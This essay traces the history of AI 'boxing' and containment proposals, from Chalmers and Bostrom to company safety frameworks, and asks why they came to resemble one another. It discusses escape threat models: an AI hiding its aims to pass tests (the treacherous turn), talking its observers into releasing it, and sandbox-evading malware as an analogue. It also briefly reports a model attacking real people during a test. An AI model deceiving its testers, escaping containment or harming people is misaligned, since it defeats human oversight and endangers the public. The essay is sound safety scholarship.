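| Chalmers (2010) | Simulated world | No contact at first | Behaviour and inner workings | None | A condition, but no test | Yes |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) | Physical box | Answers only | Perhaps in a virtual world | Memory resets | None | No |
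| Yampolskiy (2012) | Sealed machine | One-bit answers | By simple programs | By hand only | None | Yes, for communication |
| Bostrom (2014) | Physical box | Limited answers | Yes, but weak evidence | Tripwires | None | No |
| Babcock and colleagues (2016) | Layers of software | No unintended channels | Trustworthy logs | Tripwires | None | No |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) | Assumed perfect | Short list, or hidden answers | Only scoring of answers | Before people read an answer | None | No |
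| AI companies (2026) | Mainly in tests | Filters on some topics | Tests and monitoring | Filters and blocks | Company judges the safeguards adequate | Yes |

The first two columns are full, but this is weak evidence of convergence. AI boxing means restricting an AI's channels, so a proposal that did not do this would not be in the table. The other four columns are more informative, because an AI can be boxed without any of those features.

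The proposals differ even on isolation. In slides for a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), Babcock and colleagues accept that a computer with no physical connection gives an attacker nothing to attack. But they expect researchers to run AGI experiments on networked computers anyway, because they need to get work done. They suggest that the likely compromise is to set up routers that limit where messages to and from the AI can go, which is closer to company practice than to a sealed room.

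The automatic stops are less alike than they look in the table. Tripwires respond to signs of danger. The counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the memory resets in the 2012 oracle paper are also routine. Yampolskiy left the decision to stop the AI to people. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) describes his researchers pressing a reset button or cutting the power. A company's filter usually blocks only one answer, and the model keeps running.

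### Is there a rule for release?

Chalmers's is the only academic design with anything like a rule for release. In his design, people might remove the barriers in stages if they decided that the systems had "the right sort of properties".

However, he did not specify those properties, or say how to measure them or how confident people should be. In a footnote he considered when to make such decisions, without saying what they should be, and suggested that the tipping point might come when the systems began to design others as intelligent as themselves.

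Yampolskiy deliberately gave the programs that supervise his AI no option to release it, so operators can relax the limits on communication while the AI stays confined. Armstrong and O'Rourke also treat release as the failure that their oracles must avoid. In the conclusion of the 2012 oracle paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommend physical controls in all cases and give no condition for lifting them.

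The gap is more surprising in the work of Babcock and colleagues, who designed their container for tests. They explain how to keep the logs accurate and repeat a run, but not what result would justify ending containment. In their 2017 guidelines, they think developers are very unlikely to succeed on their first try at building an AI that needs no container, but they do not explain how developers would know when they had succeeded.

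Chalmers would loosen the restrictions in stages as people learned to trust an AI, whereas the guidelines call for stricter levels of containment as an AI becomes more capable. Companies do both, since a more capable model needs stronger safeguards but may still reach more users over time.

Bostrom's book has no rule for when to release an AI either, although he considered the question more closely than the others did. He held that good behaviour in the box was not enough to justify release, but he did not say how strong any other reason for trust would have to be.

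Company policies specify more clearly who decides and when. At Anthropic, for example, two executives judge whether a risk report is adequate. The company can release a model with dangerous abilities if it considers the filters and monitoring strong enough, whereas in the plan Bostrom criticised, developers remove the restrictions because the AI has passed its tests.

That plan therefore resembles only part of what researchers proposed. Chalmers came closest to recommending it, though he also wanted people to examine the systems' internal processing. The later academic designs keep the sandbox but have no procedure for letting the AI out. The table does not support the claim of convergence if that means researchers independently arrived at "test it, then let it out".

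### Different purposes

Chalmers and Babcock wanted a box for testing an AI safely. Yampolskiy and the designers of oracles wanted one that would let people safely ask an AI questions and act on its answers. These purposes call for nearly opposite designs, because people who want to understand an AI need to see as much as possible of what it does, while people who want to use its answers safely should let as little as possible out of the box.

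A thousand of Yampolskiy's one-bit answers would contain 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message. A one-megabyte log contains 8,000 times as much. The thousand answers could be very useful to scientists choosing which drugs to develop first, but would reveal little about the AI's aims. The log might reveal much more, but would also give a manipulative AI far more opportunity to influence its readers.

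Bostrom discussed boxes both for testing an AI and for using it. Companies use sandboxes mostly for testing models and filters mostly once the models are in use, so a model can move from one set of restrictions to another.

Most of these writers also regard boxing as temporary, but for different reasons. Chalmers thought people might eventually open the box. Yampolskiy thought the AI would probably get out in the end and hoped to gain time before it did. Bostrom and Babcock expected researchers to use that time to build an AI with safer goals, which would not need a box.

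Yampolskiy, one of the leading designers of boxes, shared this longer-term aim and agreed with Bostrom that a box could not replace good motives. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2013) call it misguided to rely on constraining an AI's behaviour, and argue for designing systems around what humans value.

An oracle can do its job without leaving its box, so its confinement has no planned end. But people might not need it forever. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy reports the claim that an oracle could help people build a safe, unrestricted superintelligence. The oracle would then stay in its box, and people would let a different AI act in the world.

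### Who read whom?

An author's own statement is the best evidence of borrowing. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but not which ideas came from it. An acknowledgement shows that people were in contact, and attendance at the same event shows only that they had a chance to talk.

Yampolskiy acknowledged his debt to Chalmers in the abstract of his 2012 paper, where he set out to formalise and address the "leakproofing" problem that Chalmers had presented. He also drew on computer security. In a later essay, he stressed that the confinement problem predated the singularity movement (people who expected AI to improve itself explosively) and credited Lampson's 1973 note, which was not about superintelligence.

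In his review of proposals for controlling superintelligence, Yampolskiy traced the idea of sealed hardware to thinkers such as Eric Drexler, who had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could safely study and use their outputs. Yampolskiy credited Bostrom with proposing the oracle.

Chalmers, in turn, cited Yudkowsky's role-play games when he argued that an AI could talk its way out. He also referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from the Singularity Institute, for more specific rules than his own.

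His rules changed between the talk and the paper. *The leakproof singularity* records that he told his audience in October 2009 to allow "no external input". In print he advised minimising input instead, because he had recognised that a simulated world's design would always reveal something about its designers.

### Was Bostrom a borrower?

Bostrom had certainly borrowed from others by 2012. The oracle paper he wrote with Armstrong and Sandberg cites Chalmers's 2010 paper and Yudkowsky's games. The three authors thank 13 people for their help, including Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute.

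Their reference list also includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then in preparation with a different subtitle, so he was working on the book while he and his co-authors were using the earlier literature on boxing.

Before Bostrom argued against the sandbox plan, Chalmers had written that a superintelligence with some knowledge of people could act in ways that would make its observers let it out. Bostrom had good reason to know this passage when he described the treacherous turn. But we can't tell from the citation whether he took the point from Chalmers, and anyone who has thought about how people behave in job interviews might reach it independently. Bostrom added a name and a fuller account of why weak and strong systems would behave differently.

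The documented borrowing of the oracle idea is by Yampolskiy from Bostrom. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity*, which has "Oracle AI" among its keywords, appeared in January 2012, about five months before the oracle paper, but he could credit Bostrom because the idea was already known. The oracle paper's reference list does not include Yampolskiy, so its likeness to his protocol is not evidence of borrowing from him.

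### The tripwire and a circular citation

In their 2016 paper, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy cited Yampolskiy's earlier work, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but not Bostrom, Chalmers or the 2012 oracle paper. A reader with only that reference list might conclude that they developed their container independently of Bostrom's book, even though it included tripwires.

Babcock and colleagues were probably influenced by Bostrom. One of their workshop slides has the heading "Convergent Instrumental Goals", which is Bostrom's term, and lists goals that include gaining outside resources and scoring well on tests. A shared phrase is better evidence of influence than a shared idea, because two people are less likely to invent the same unusual wording.

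In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues credit Bostrom with suggesting tripwires and take their list of dangerous abilities from his book. Their own contribution was to work out how a container could protect the tripwires from the AI.

Babcock and colleagues' guidelines also cite the 2012 oracle paper, but oddly, they cite it alongside Yampolskiy's paper when crediting Yampolskiy with ways of limiting an AI's communication. Readers would have to check the reference to learn that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the oracle paper.

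Armstrong's own citations can mislead in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke's 2017 abstract cites the 2016 container paper when it defines an oracle, although Armstrong had published a long paper on oracles in 2012. A historian who relied on this citation would credit Babcock with an idea that Armstrong and Bostrom had already developed.

Armstrong had also given a talk in the same workshop series as Babcock. In his slides, he listed counterfactual questions and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers as safe to ask an oracle, and suggested using an oracle to choose which projects to fund. The two designs of 2017 and his 2019 example of a funder develop these ideas. The workshop may explain why he knew the container paper, but neither set of slides mentions a conversation between Armstrong and Babcock.

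Personal and financial ties also make it harder to treat the academic proposals as independent discoveries. Jaan Tallinn, whose call for toy models led to Armstrong's shopkeeper game, helped fund the 2017 guidelines. Yampolskiy's co-author Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

### Likeness without a record

Company practice has the weakest documented connection to these papers. Anthropic loosely modelled its original safety levels on those used in biology laboratories, a different source from Chalmers or Bostrom. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would misuse it.

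The 2017 guidelines contain one link to a future company leader. Babcock and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, is now Anthropic's chief executive. The citation doesn't show that Amodei used the guidelines.

Even so, one of Chalmers's suggestions closely resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help improve its successors. He proposed giving the first AIs a strong aversion to creating further systems, so that people could study each generation before it produced the next. He called the result a "cautious intelligence explosion".

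Both ideas put a period of study between one generation and the next, but Chalmers would have built the restraint into the AI's values, while Anthropic imposes it as a company rule. Amodei may have known Chalmers's paper, but the general resemblance is not enough to show that he did. Chalmers's row and the companies' row match best in the last column of the table, yet they are also among those with the least evidence of borrowing between them.

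### The AI in the next laboratory

A good box protects people only from the AI inside it, not from an unboxed AI that somebody else builds. In an online discussion of oracles, one commenter said that everyone who had done useful work on them understood this. The commenter thought that letting several organisations run oracles for a long time would end in disaster, and that the real question was what one project could achieve if it had the only oracle for six months.

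The risk of an escape depends heavily on how many projects run a boxed AI and for how long. Suppose that each boxed AI has a 2% chance of escaping in any year. A single project that runs one for six months faces a risk of about 1%. If five projects each run one for five years, and the chances are independent, the risk that at least one AI escapes is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40%. These figures are invented, and they leave out any project that does not use a box.

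A second commenter objected that the papers did not make this point. Chalmers in 2010, both 2012 papers and the 2016 container paper discussed whether containment could work, which gave the impression that a successful box would be enough. The first commenter replied that researchers avoided the subject in public because a plan for one project to gain a decisive lead sounds like a request to run the world. Nobody can check what researchers privately believed, but the papers offer some evidence.

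Earlier in his paper, Chalmers warned that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints. He also recalled a discussion at West Point, the US military academy, where people thought that preventing AI research at home would make a foreign power more likely to build the first such system. He then largely set these practical problems aside, and they play no part in his discussion of the leakproof world.

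Yampolskiy also knew about the problem. In his 2012 review, he described proposals to limit the production of powerful processors and to build a worldwide monitoring system to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. But he treated these as alternatives to boxing and did not ask whether a box would need them too.

The conclusion of the 2012 oracle paper supports the second commenter most clearly. In it, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say that physical controls are not enough to make an oracle safe, and the reasons they give concern the oracle itself. They recommend exploring oracles because containing one is a simpler problem than making a general AI safe, but they do not add that a rival might choose the general AI. Armstrong and Bostrom studied such rivalry elsewhere, in a model of an AI race they wrote with Carl Shulman.

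Babcock and colleagues cite that model in their 2017 guidelines when they argue for cheaper containment that more projects might accept. Wider adoption would reduce the number of unboxed AIs, but the guidelines do not discuss what a boxed AI could do about those still unboxed.

The second commenter was therefore mostly right about the gap, but the papers do not present a successful box as a complete solution. Chalmers and Yampolskiy wanted to reduce the danger or gain time, and Babcock and colleagues explicitly said that containment was not a long-term answer. They did not explain how the time gained in one laboratory would help if another did not wait.

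Later writing dealt with this more directly. Bostrom noted in 2014 that another project could build a dangerous AI while a careful one kept its own system too weak to do harm. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* extends the point to boxing and tripwires, which may only delay superintelligence until a less careful group builds an unrestricted one. Turchin called boxing a "local solution" in 2021 because some developers might refuse to use it out of negligence or malice. His list of ways his container could fail includes the possibility that preventing a dangerous AI in one place leads to one appearing elsewhere.

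## Why did the proposals come to resemble one another?

Four explanations could account for the likeness. The problem may leave designers few sensible options. Designers may have taken their schemes from other fields, such as medicine or biology. Many of them may have belonged to one small community and started from the same assumptions. And companies may have copied one another. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

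| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The problem forces the structure | People with no contact reach the same scheme, while people who see the problem differently do not |
| Borrowing from other fields | Designers name the field they borrowed from, and keep details that suit it better than AI |
| A small community | Shared employers, meetings and funders, and less likeness among outsiders |
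| Companies copying one another | Policies follow soon after the first one or after a new rule, and look like earlier ones |

### A decision in two stages

Suppose a company has built a new system and thinks it is 80% likely to be harmless. A harmless system is worth 100 units once everyone can use it. A harmful one would do 1,000 units of irreversible damage. Releasing the system immediately is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 on average, so the company would do better to scrap it, which is worth 0.

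Now suppose the company can first test the system in isolation, where it can do no damage, at a cost of 5 units. The test catches 90% of harmful systems and passes every harmless one, and the company releases whatever passes. The chance that it releases a harmful system falls to 2%, and the average rises to 80 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 5 = 55.

The result improves again if, after the trial, the company gives the system to a few users for a while. The delay loses 2 units. With so few users, a harmful system does only 10 units of damage, and the company notices half the time. The average is now 80 − 5 − 2 − 0.02 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 62.8.

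The best plan is therefore to isolate the system, observe it and proceed in steps. The calculation does not assume that the system is an AI, but its result depends on other assumptions. The next table shows how immediate release compares with the single isolated trial when one assumption changes at a time. Scrapping the system is always worth 0.

| Change to the example | Release now | Trial first | Best choice |
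|---|---|---|---|
| None | −120 | 55 | Trial |
| The company can recall a harmful system after 20 units of damage | 76 | 74.6 | Release now |
| The trial exposes only 10% of harmful systems | −120 | −105 | Scrap |
| The chance that the system is harmful is 95% | −945 | −95 | Scrap |

Isolation also matters only if people have to run the system to learn about it. Engineers can learn most of what they need to know about a bridge from its plans, so they do not first build one in isolation to test it.

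The third row describes Bostrom's worry about an AI that hides its aims. In the original example, releasing the systems that pass a trial is better than scrapping everything only if the trial exposes more than 62.5% of harmful systems. This may explain why most of the academic designs include isolation but no rule for release. Researchers expected that a superintelligence might fool its testers, so a pass could not justify letting it out, though they might still learn something by running it in a box. Companies worry more about what customers will do with a model, which is easier to test. They can also withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, which brings their situation closer to the second row.

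### Medicine, biology and malware

The best evidence that the problem forces this structure would be several people arriving at it without knowing of one another's work. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 of them, and he concluded that many discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on the problem.

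Independent discoverers can share a background. Newton and Leibniz had read some of the same mathematicians before each developed calculus. Their work counts as a multiple discovery because neither took the decisive step from the other. Similarly, two AI researchers who had both read Lampson on programs that leak data could independently invent a better box, provided neither had already seen the other's.

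Few of the AI proposals meet this standard. Yampolskiy set out to improve on Chalmers, and Bostrom's oracle paper cites Chalmers too. Other fields provide a better test, because the people who designed their safeguards were not thinking about AI.

Drug trials are the closest match. A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, then gives it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to look for harmful effects and find a tolerable dose. A second phase involves up to several hundred patients, and a third may involve thousands. Regulators then decide whether to approve the drug, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it is on sale.

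As the calculation would predict, this scheme has a rule for release, because a drug cannot behave well in order to win approval. An early stage can still mislead people about the next one. In 2006, six volunteers in London received a new antibody drug, minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of a dose that animals had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Regulators afterwards advised companies to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before giving it to others.

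The history of drug trials also counts against the idea that the problem forces the solution. People had faced much the same decision about new medicines for centuries, but the United States did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it until 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. It wrote the three phases into its rules in 1963, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Testing in phases had been worthwhile all along, but it took disasters and laws to make companies adopt it.

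Biologists also isolate and observe microbes. US guidance describes four biosafety levels, with restrictions that increase with the danger, as they do in the 2017 containment guidelines. Level 1 covers microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola and requires airtight suits or sealed cabinets. Biologists do not plan to release the microbes, so a biosafety laboratory is more like an oracle's box than like the sandbox plan that Bostrom criticised.

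However, biologists have relaxed restrictions on whole kinds of research. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different species. They recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, and using bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Weakening the organism resembles what Bostrom later called stunting. Over the following years, US authorities loosened their rules as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared.

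Malware analysts have encountered the closest thing to a treacherous turn. Some email filters open each attachment in a virtual machine and deliver it if nothing suspicious happens. Malware authors therefore write programs that look for signs of a virtual machine, wait several minutes, or do nothing until somebody moves the mouse. Such a program does nothing suspicious in the box and attacks after its release. The malware author plans this rather than the program, but the filter fails for the reason Bostrom gave. Analysts have responded by making their sandboxes look more like ordinary computers.

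This is weaker evidence of independent invention, because designers of AI containers knew computer security research and used it. Babcock and colleagues considered malware containment the most similar well-studied problem, though with significantly different requirements. In their 2017 guidelines, they suggested that existing work on honeypots could help researchers build fake escape routes. They also considered imitating a processor one instruction at a time, a malware analysis technique that makes programs run much more slowly.

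AI researchers who proposed containment noticed that they had one advantage over other security specialists. Secrecy is usually poor protection for a computer system, because attackers can study the system from outside. A contained AI learns only from the information researchers give it, so they have a better chance of hiding the container's details from it.

### Did AI researchers copy these fields?

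Some developers said they had borrowed ideas, as Anthropic did when it based its safety levels on those for biology laboratories. In the 2023 announcement of its policy, Anthropic placed a chess program at level 1 and said it thought its own models were at level 2, for systems showing early signs of dangerous abilities. It had not yet defined level 4. Anthropic also compared the policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, and thanked ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for originating the broader framework that inspired its approach.

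Biology was therefore only one of Anthropic's sources, and biosafety levels were an imperfect fit for AI. A laboratory can usually choose a biosafety level by identifying the microbe, but a company can't look up the level of a new AI model and has to measure what the model can do. Anthropic anticipated part of this difficulty in 2023, when it contrasted the relatively stable biosafety system with its own need for rapid revision.

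By February 2026 the difficulty had become serious. Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Borrowing would produce this kind of misfit, since the levels came from a field where danger is easier to classify.

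Other designers borrowed from other fields. Turchin took four levels of defence from nuclear power plants. Babcock and colleagues applied the principle of "defense in depth" to their layers of software, citing a guide from the US National Security Agency. These examples do not show whether the proposals resemble one another more because of borrowing or because of the problem itself, because people look for models in fields whose problems resemble their own, and those fields may have developed layers for the same reasons.

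Numbered levels are better evidence of borrowing than a stepwise approach, because the calculation justifies proceeding in steps but not sorting every system into one of four numbered classes.

### A small community

Two works that do not cite each other can look independent even when their authors have met or read each other's drafts. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an example. In January 2011 the institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford six years earlier, held its first conference devoted to AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, more than three years before it came out. One speaker was Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind.

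Sandberg does not say what the manuscript contained about boxing or whether Hassabis read it. He worked at the institute and co-authored the oracle paper, and he warns that his history is not unbiased. But the episode shows why publication dates are a poor guide to who could have influenced whom.

In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. While he was writing the book, a study group discussed his drafts and wrote papers on related subjects. The three people who wrote the oracle paper all worked at the institute. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) traces some of the friendships to an earlier online community, the Extropians, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to it. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom and later wrote a paper with him.

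Other meeting places grew out of the institute. In 2006 it helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which led to LessWrong, the forum that hosted the reading group on Bostrom's book. The institute's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of CSER at Cambridge. CSER's criticism of the impossibility proof therefore came from what Sandberg calls a sibling institute, although its arguments were sound.

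Several people also link this community to the AI companies:

- Paul Christiano wrote about cryptographic boxes for AI in 2010. He spent a period at Bostrom's institute and later founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. That group's framework inspired Anthropic's policy.
- Allan Dafoe set up the institute's programme on AI governance in 2017. He was later one of the three authors who announced Google DeepMind's safety framework, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*.
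- Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that came out of a workshop at the institute. OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2 a year later.
- Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote around the time the book appeared that it was "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough.

These connections partly fill the gap in the citation record between the philosophers and the companies. They make it hard to believe that the companies developed their safeguards without knowing Bostrom's arguments, but the companies may not have used them. Altman's praise for the book does not show that it influenced the release of GPT-2, and OpenAI's published reasons concerned spammers and propagandists.

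In their sociological study *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe how such a community sustains itself. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Armstrong's 2019 oracle contest combined an online forum with a prize.

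Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, joins a technology company and spends evenings reading papers on how to make language models safer. Such a student could bring Bostrom's ideas into a company without citing him. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, such as researchers who study the harm AI already does. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from their work how far belonging to the AI safety community changed what people proposed.

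Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of the burdens of academic life by building their own intellectual world outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths. A political scientist in the reading group on Bostrom's book had complained that other members kept writing "we" and "us", as if everyone who designed AI would behave in similar, well-meaning ways. That assumption could be one reason so many of the papers said little about an unboxed AI in another laboratory.

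Funding is a weaker explanation for where the ideas came from. Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures supported the container papers of 2016 and 2017, and Babcock and colleagues say that Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute helped fund Yampolskiy's work on the guidelines. But Chalmers's paper, the oracle paper and Bostrom's book came earlier. Between 2005 and 2016, Bostrom's institute received 60% of its money from an Oxford school endowed by the computing entrepreneur James Martin, 20% from a reinsurance company and 20% from private donors.

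The institute's funding rose after the book succeeded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with risks from AI, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Donors could have helped these ideas spread and survive, but most of the money arrived too late to have produced them.

### Why companies might copy one another

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Governments and other powerful bodies can demand the same thing of every organisation. Organisations that do not know what works may copy one that seems successful. Professionals with similar training carry the same practices from one employer to another. Dafoe's move from Oxford to Google DeepMind is an example of the third pressure, so this explanation overlaps with the one about a small community.

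AI companies are likely to copy one another because nobody knows which safeguards will be enough. GovAI notes that Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt broadly similar ones. It has an obvious interest in claiming this, but Google DeepMind also said that its framework followed an emerging approach.

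Anthropic wanted others to copy it. In 2023 it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safer, and it still says its way of managing risk should be "exportable". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise hoped that collaboration would lead to common standards. Companies trying to agree on a standard will produce similar policies even if they would have written different ones alone.

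Governments added pressure. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to test their models for severe risks and take any necessary precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only three had already published detailed policies. One was Google DeepMind, which published its framework four days before the summit opened. By December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had assessed the frameworks of 12 developers.

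METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. A public promise without a penalty was therefore enough to get many companies, but not all, to publish a framework.

The pressure has since grown, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk have also helped write the rules. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the European Commission appointed one of the best known, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair a working group on its code of practice. An idea that begins in a small community can thus later reach companies as a legal requirement.

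In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hopes other companies will make similar changes. GovAI fears that some will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Their response will be a useful test of whether companies mainly copy the leader or follow their own views of the danger, because Anthropic's weaker promises should spread along with its risk reports only if they mainly copy.

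Copying best explains the similarities among the company frameworks written since 2023, but it cannot explain why Chalmers described a gradual release in 2010 or why OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages in 2019, before there was an industry custom to copy.

### Do broad categories create the likeness?

Some of the likeness may come from describing the proposals in very general terms. "Isolate, observe and proceed in steps" also fits a learner driver, who practises on quiet roads with an instructor before driving alone. A likeness this general does not show that one proposal influenced another.

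A match on unusual details is much better evidence of contact between two schemes than a match on general ones. Suppose that 80% of cautious schemes isolate the dangerous thing, 80% observe it and 80% proceed in steps, and that these features are independent. Two unrelated schemes will then both have all three features about 26% of the time (0.8<sup>6</sup>). If each of the three features appeared in only 10% of schemes, this would happen once in a million cases (0.1<sup>6</sup>).

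The same problem affects comparisons between companies. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to update the policy periodically as a shared element, which almost any company could truthfully claim about any policy. METR warns that each policy is unique. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular uses of AI instead of focusing on catastrophes. xAI and Magic rely much more than most companies on scores in standard tests.

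*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses a finer scale, with 65 separate judgements on each of 12 companies. Two policies that both have a section on accountability can differ on many of those 65 points.

Across the AI proposals, unusual details such as tripwires and numbered levels tend to have a known source. But isolation, observation and gradual steps are so common among cautious people that the proposals could have come to share them without borrowing.

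### People who did not converge

Several people who thought about powerful AI proposed something quite different. Most of them rejected one of the assumptions in the two-stage decision.

*Superintelligence 13* quotes Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who regarded the control of AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He expected people to reprogram an AI if they disliked its decisions. He thought it highly improbable that engineers would build an AI that nobody could alter, and saw no clear advantage for an AI in making itself unalterable. In the example's terms, Kelly believed that people could recall a harmful system before it did much damage, in which case immediate release is the best choice.

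Kelly supported his view by observing that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That is no longer true, since Anthropic and AISI regretted Claude Mythos 5's attack on real people during a test. But its developers could still change their methods, and newer models have behaved better in tests, which is roughly what Kelly expected. His argument works as long as people can notice a mistake and correct it in time. Bostrom worried about a system that would prevent them from doing either.

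The economist Robin Hanson thought that a population of AIs could live under the same laws and customs that keep the peace among people, and that this mattered more than giving each AI the right values. Most people do not know whether their neighbours share their values, but these institutions let them live beside one another safely. Hanson also disputed how much damage one badly behaved AI could do if many others had reason to restrain it. Bostrom doubted that this would restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so the disagreement depends largely on whether any single AI will get that far ahead.

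Eric Drexler, who joined Bostrom's institute in 2011, questioned whether people needed to build the kind of AI that boxes are meant to contain. According to Sandberg's summary, Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that many tasks do not require an AI that acts like an agent with its own goals. An economy could instead use a wide range of AI services, which would be closer to what engineers and companies usually build. These services could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks of an agent.

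The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, reached the opposite conclusion from Kelly. It wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build one with anything like present methods, we should expect human extinction. This is close to the last row of the table, where the system is 95% likely to be harmful. Even a perfect trial would then only break even, because running it would subtract 5 units and the chance of a harmless system would add only 5. MIRI wants governments to act because one company that scraps its own system does not stop the others.

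Most of these people belonged to the same small community as Bostrom but disagreed with him, so membership was not enough to produce agreement. Hanson was a research associate of Bostrom's institute, Drexler worked there for more than a decade, and MIRI had been part of the community from the beginning. They disagreed because they made different assumptions about how much damage one system could do, what kind of system people would build and how likely it was to be harmful. Their disagreement supports the first explanation, that people who see the same problem tend to reach the same structure.

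But the community also did much to define the problem. According to Sandberg, Bostrom's institute formalised the arguments about a superintelligence's goals on which his book relies. Designers who accepted his picture of a single powerful agent whose escape nobody could reverse had good reason to build a box around it. Lampson, by contrast, had worried only about leaks, so he let customers read a program's answers freely.
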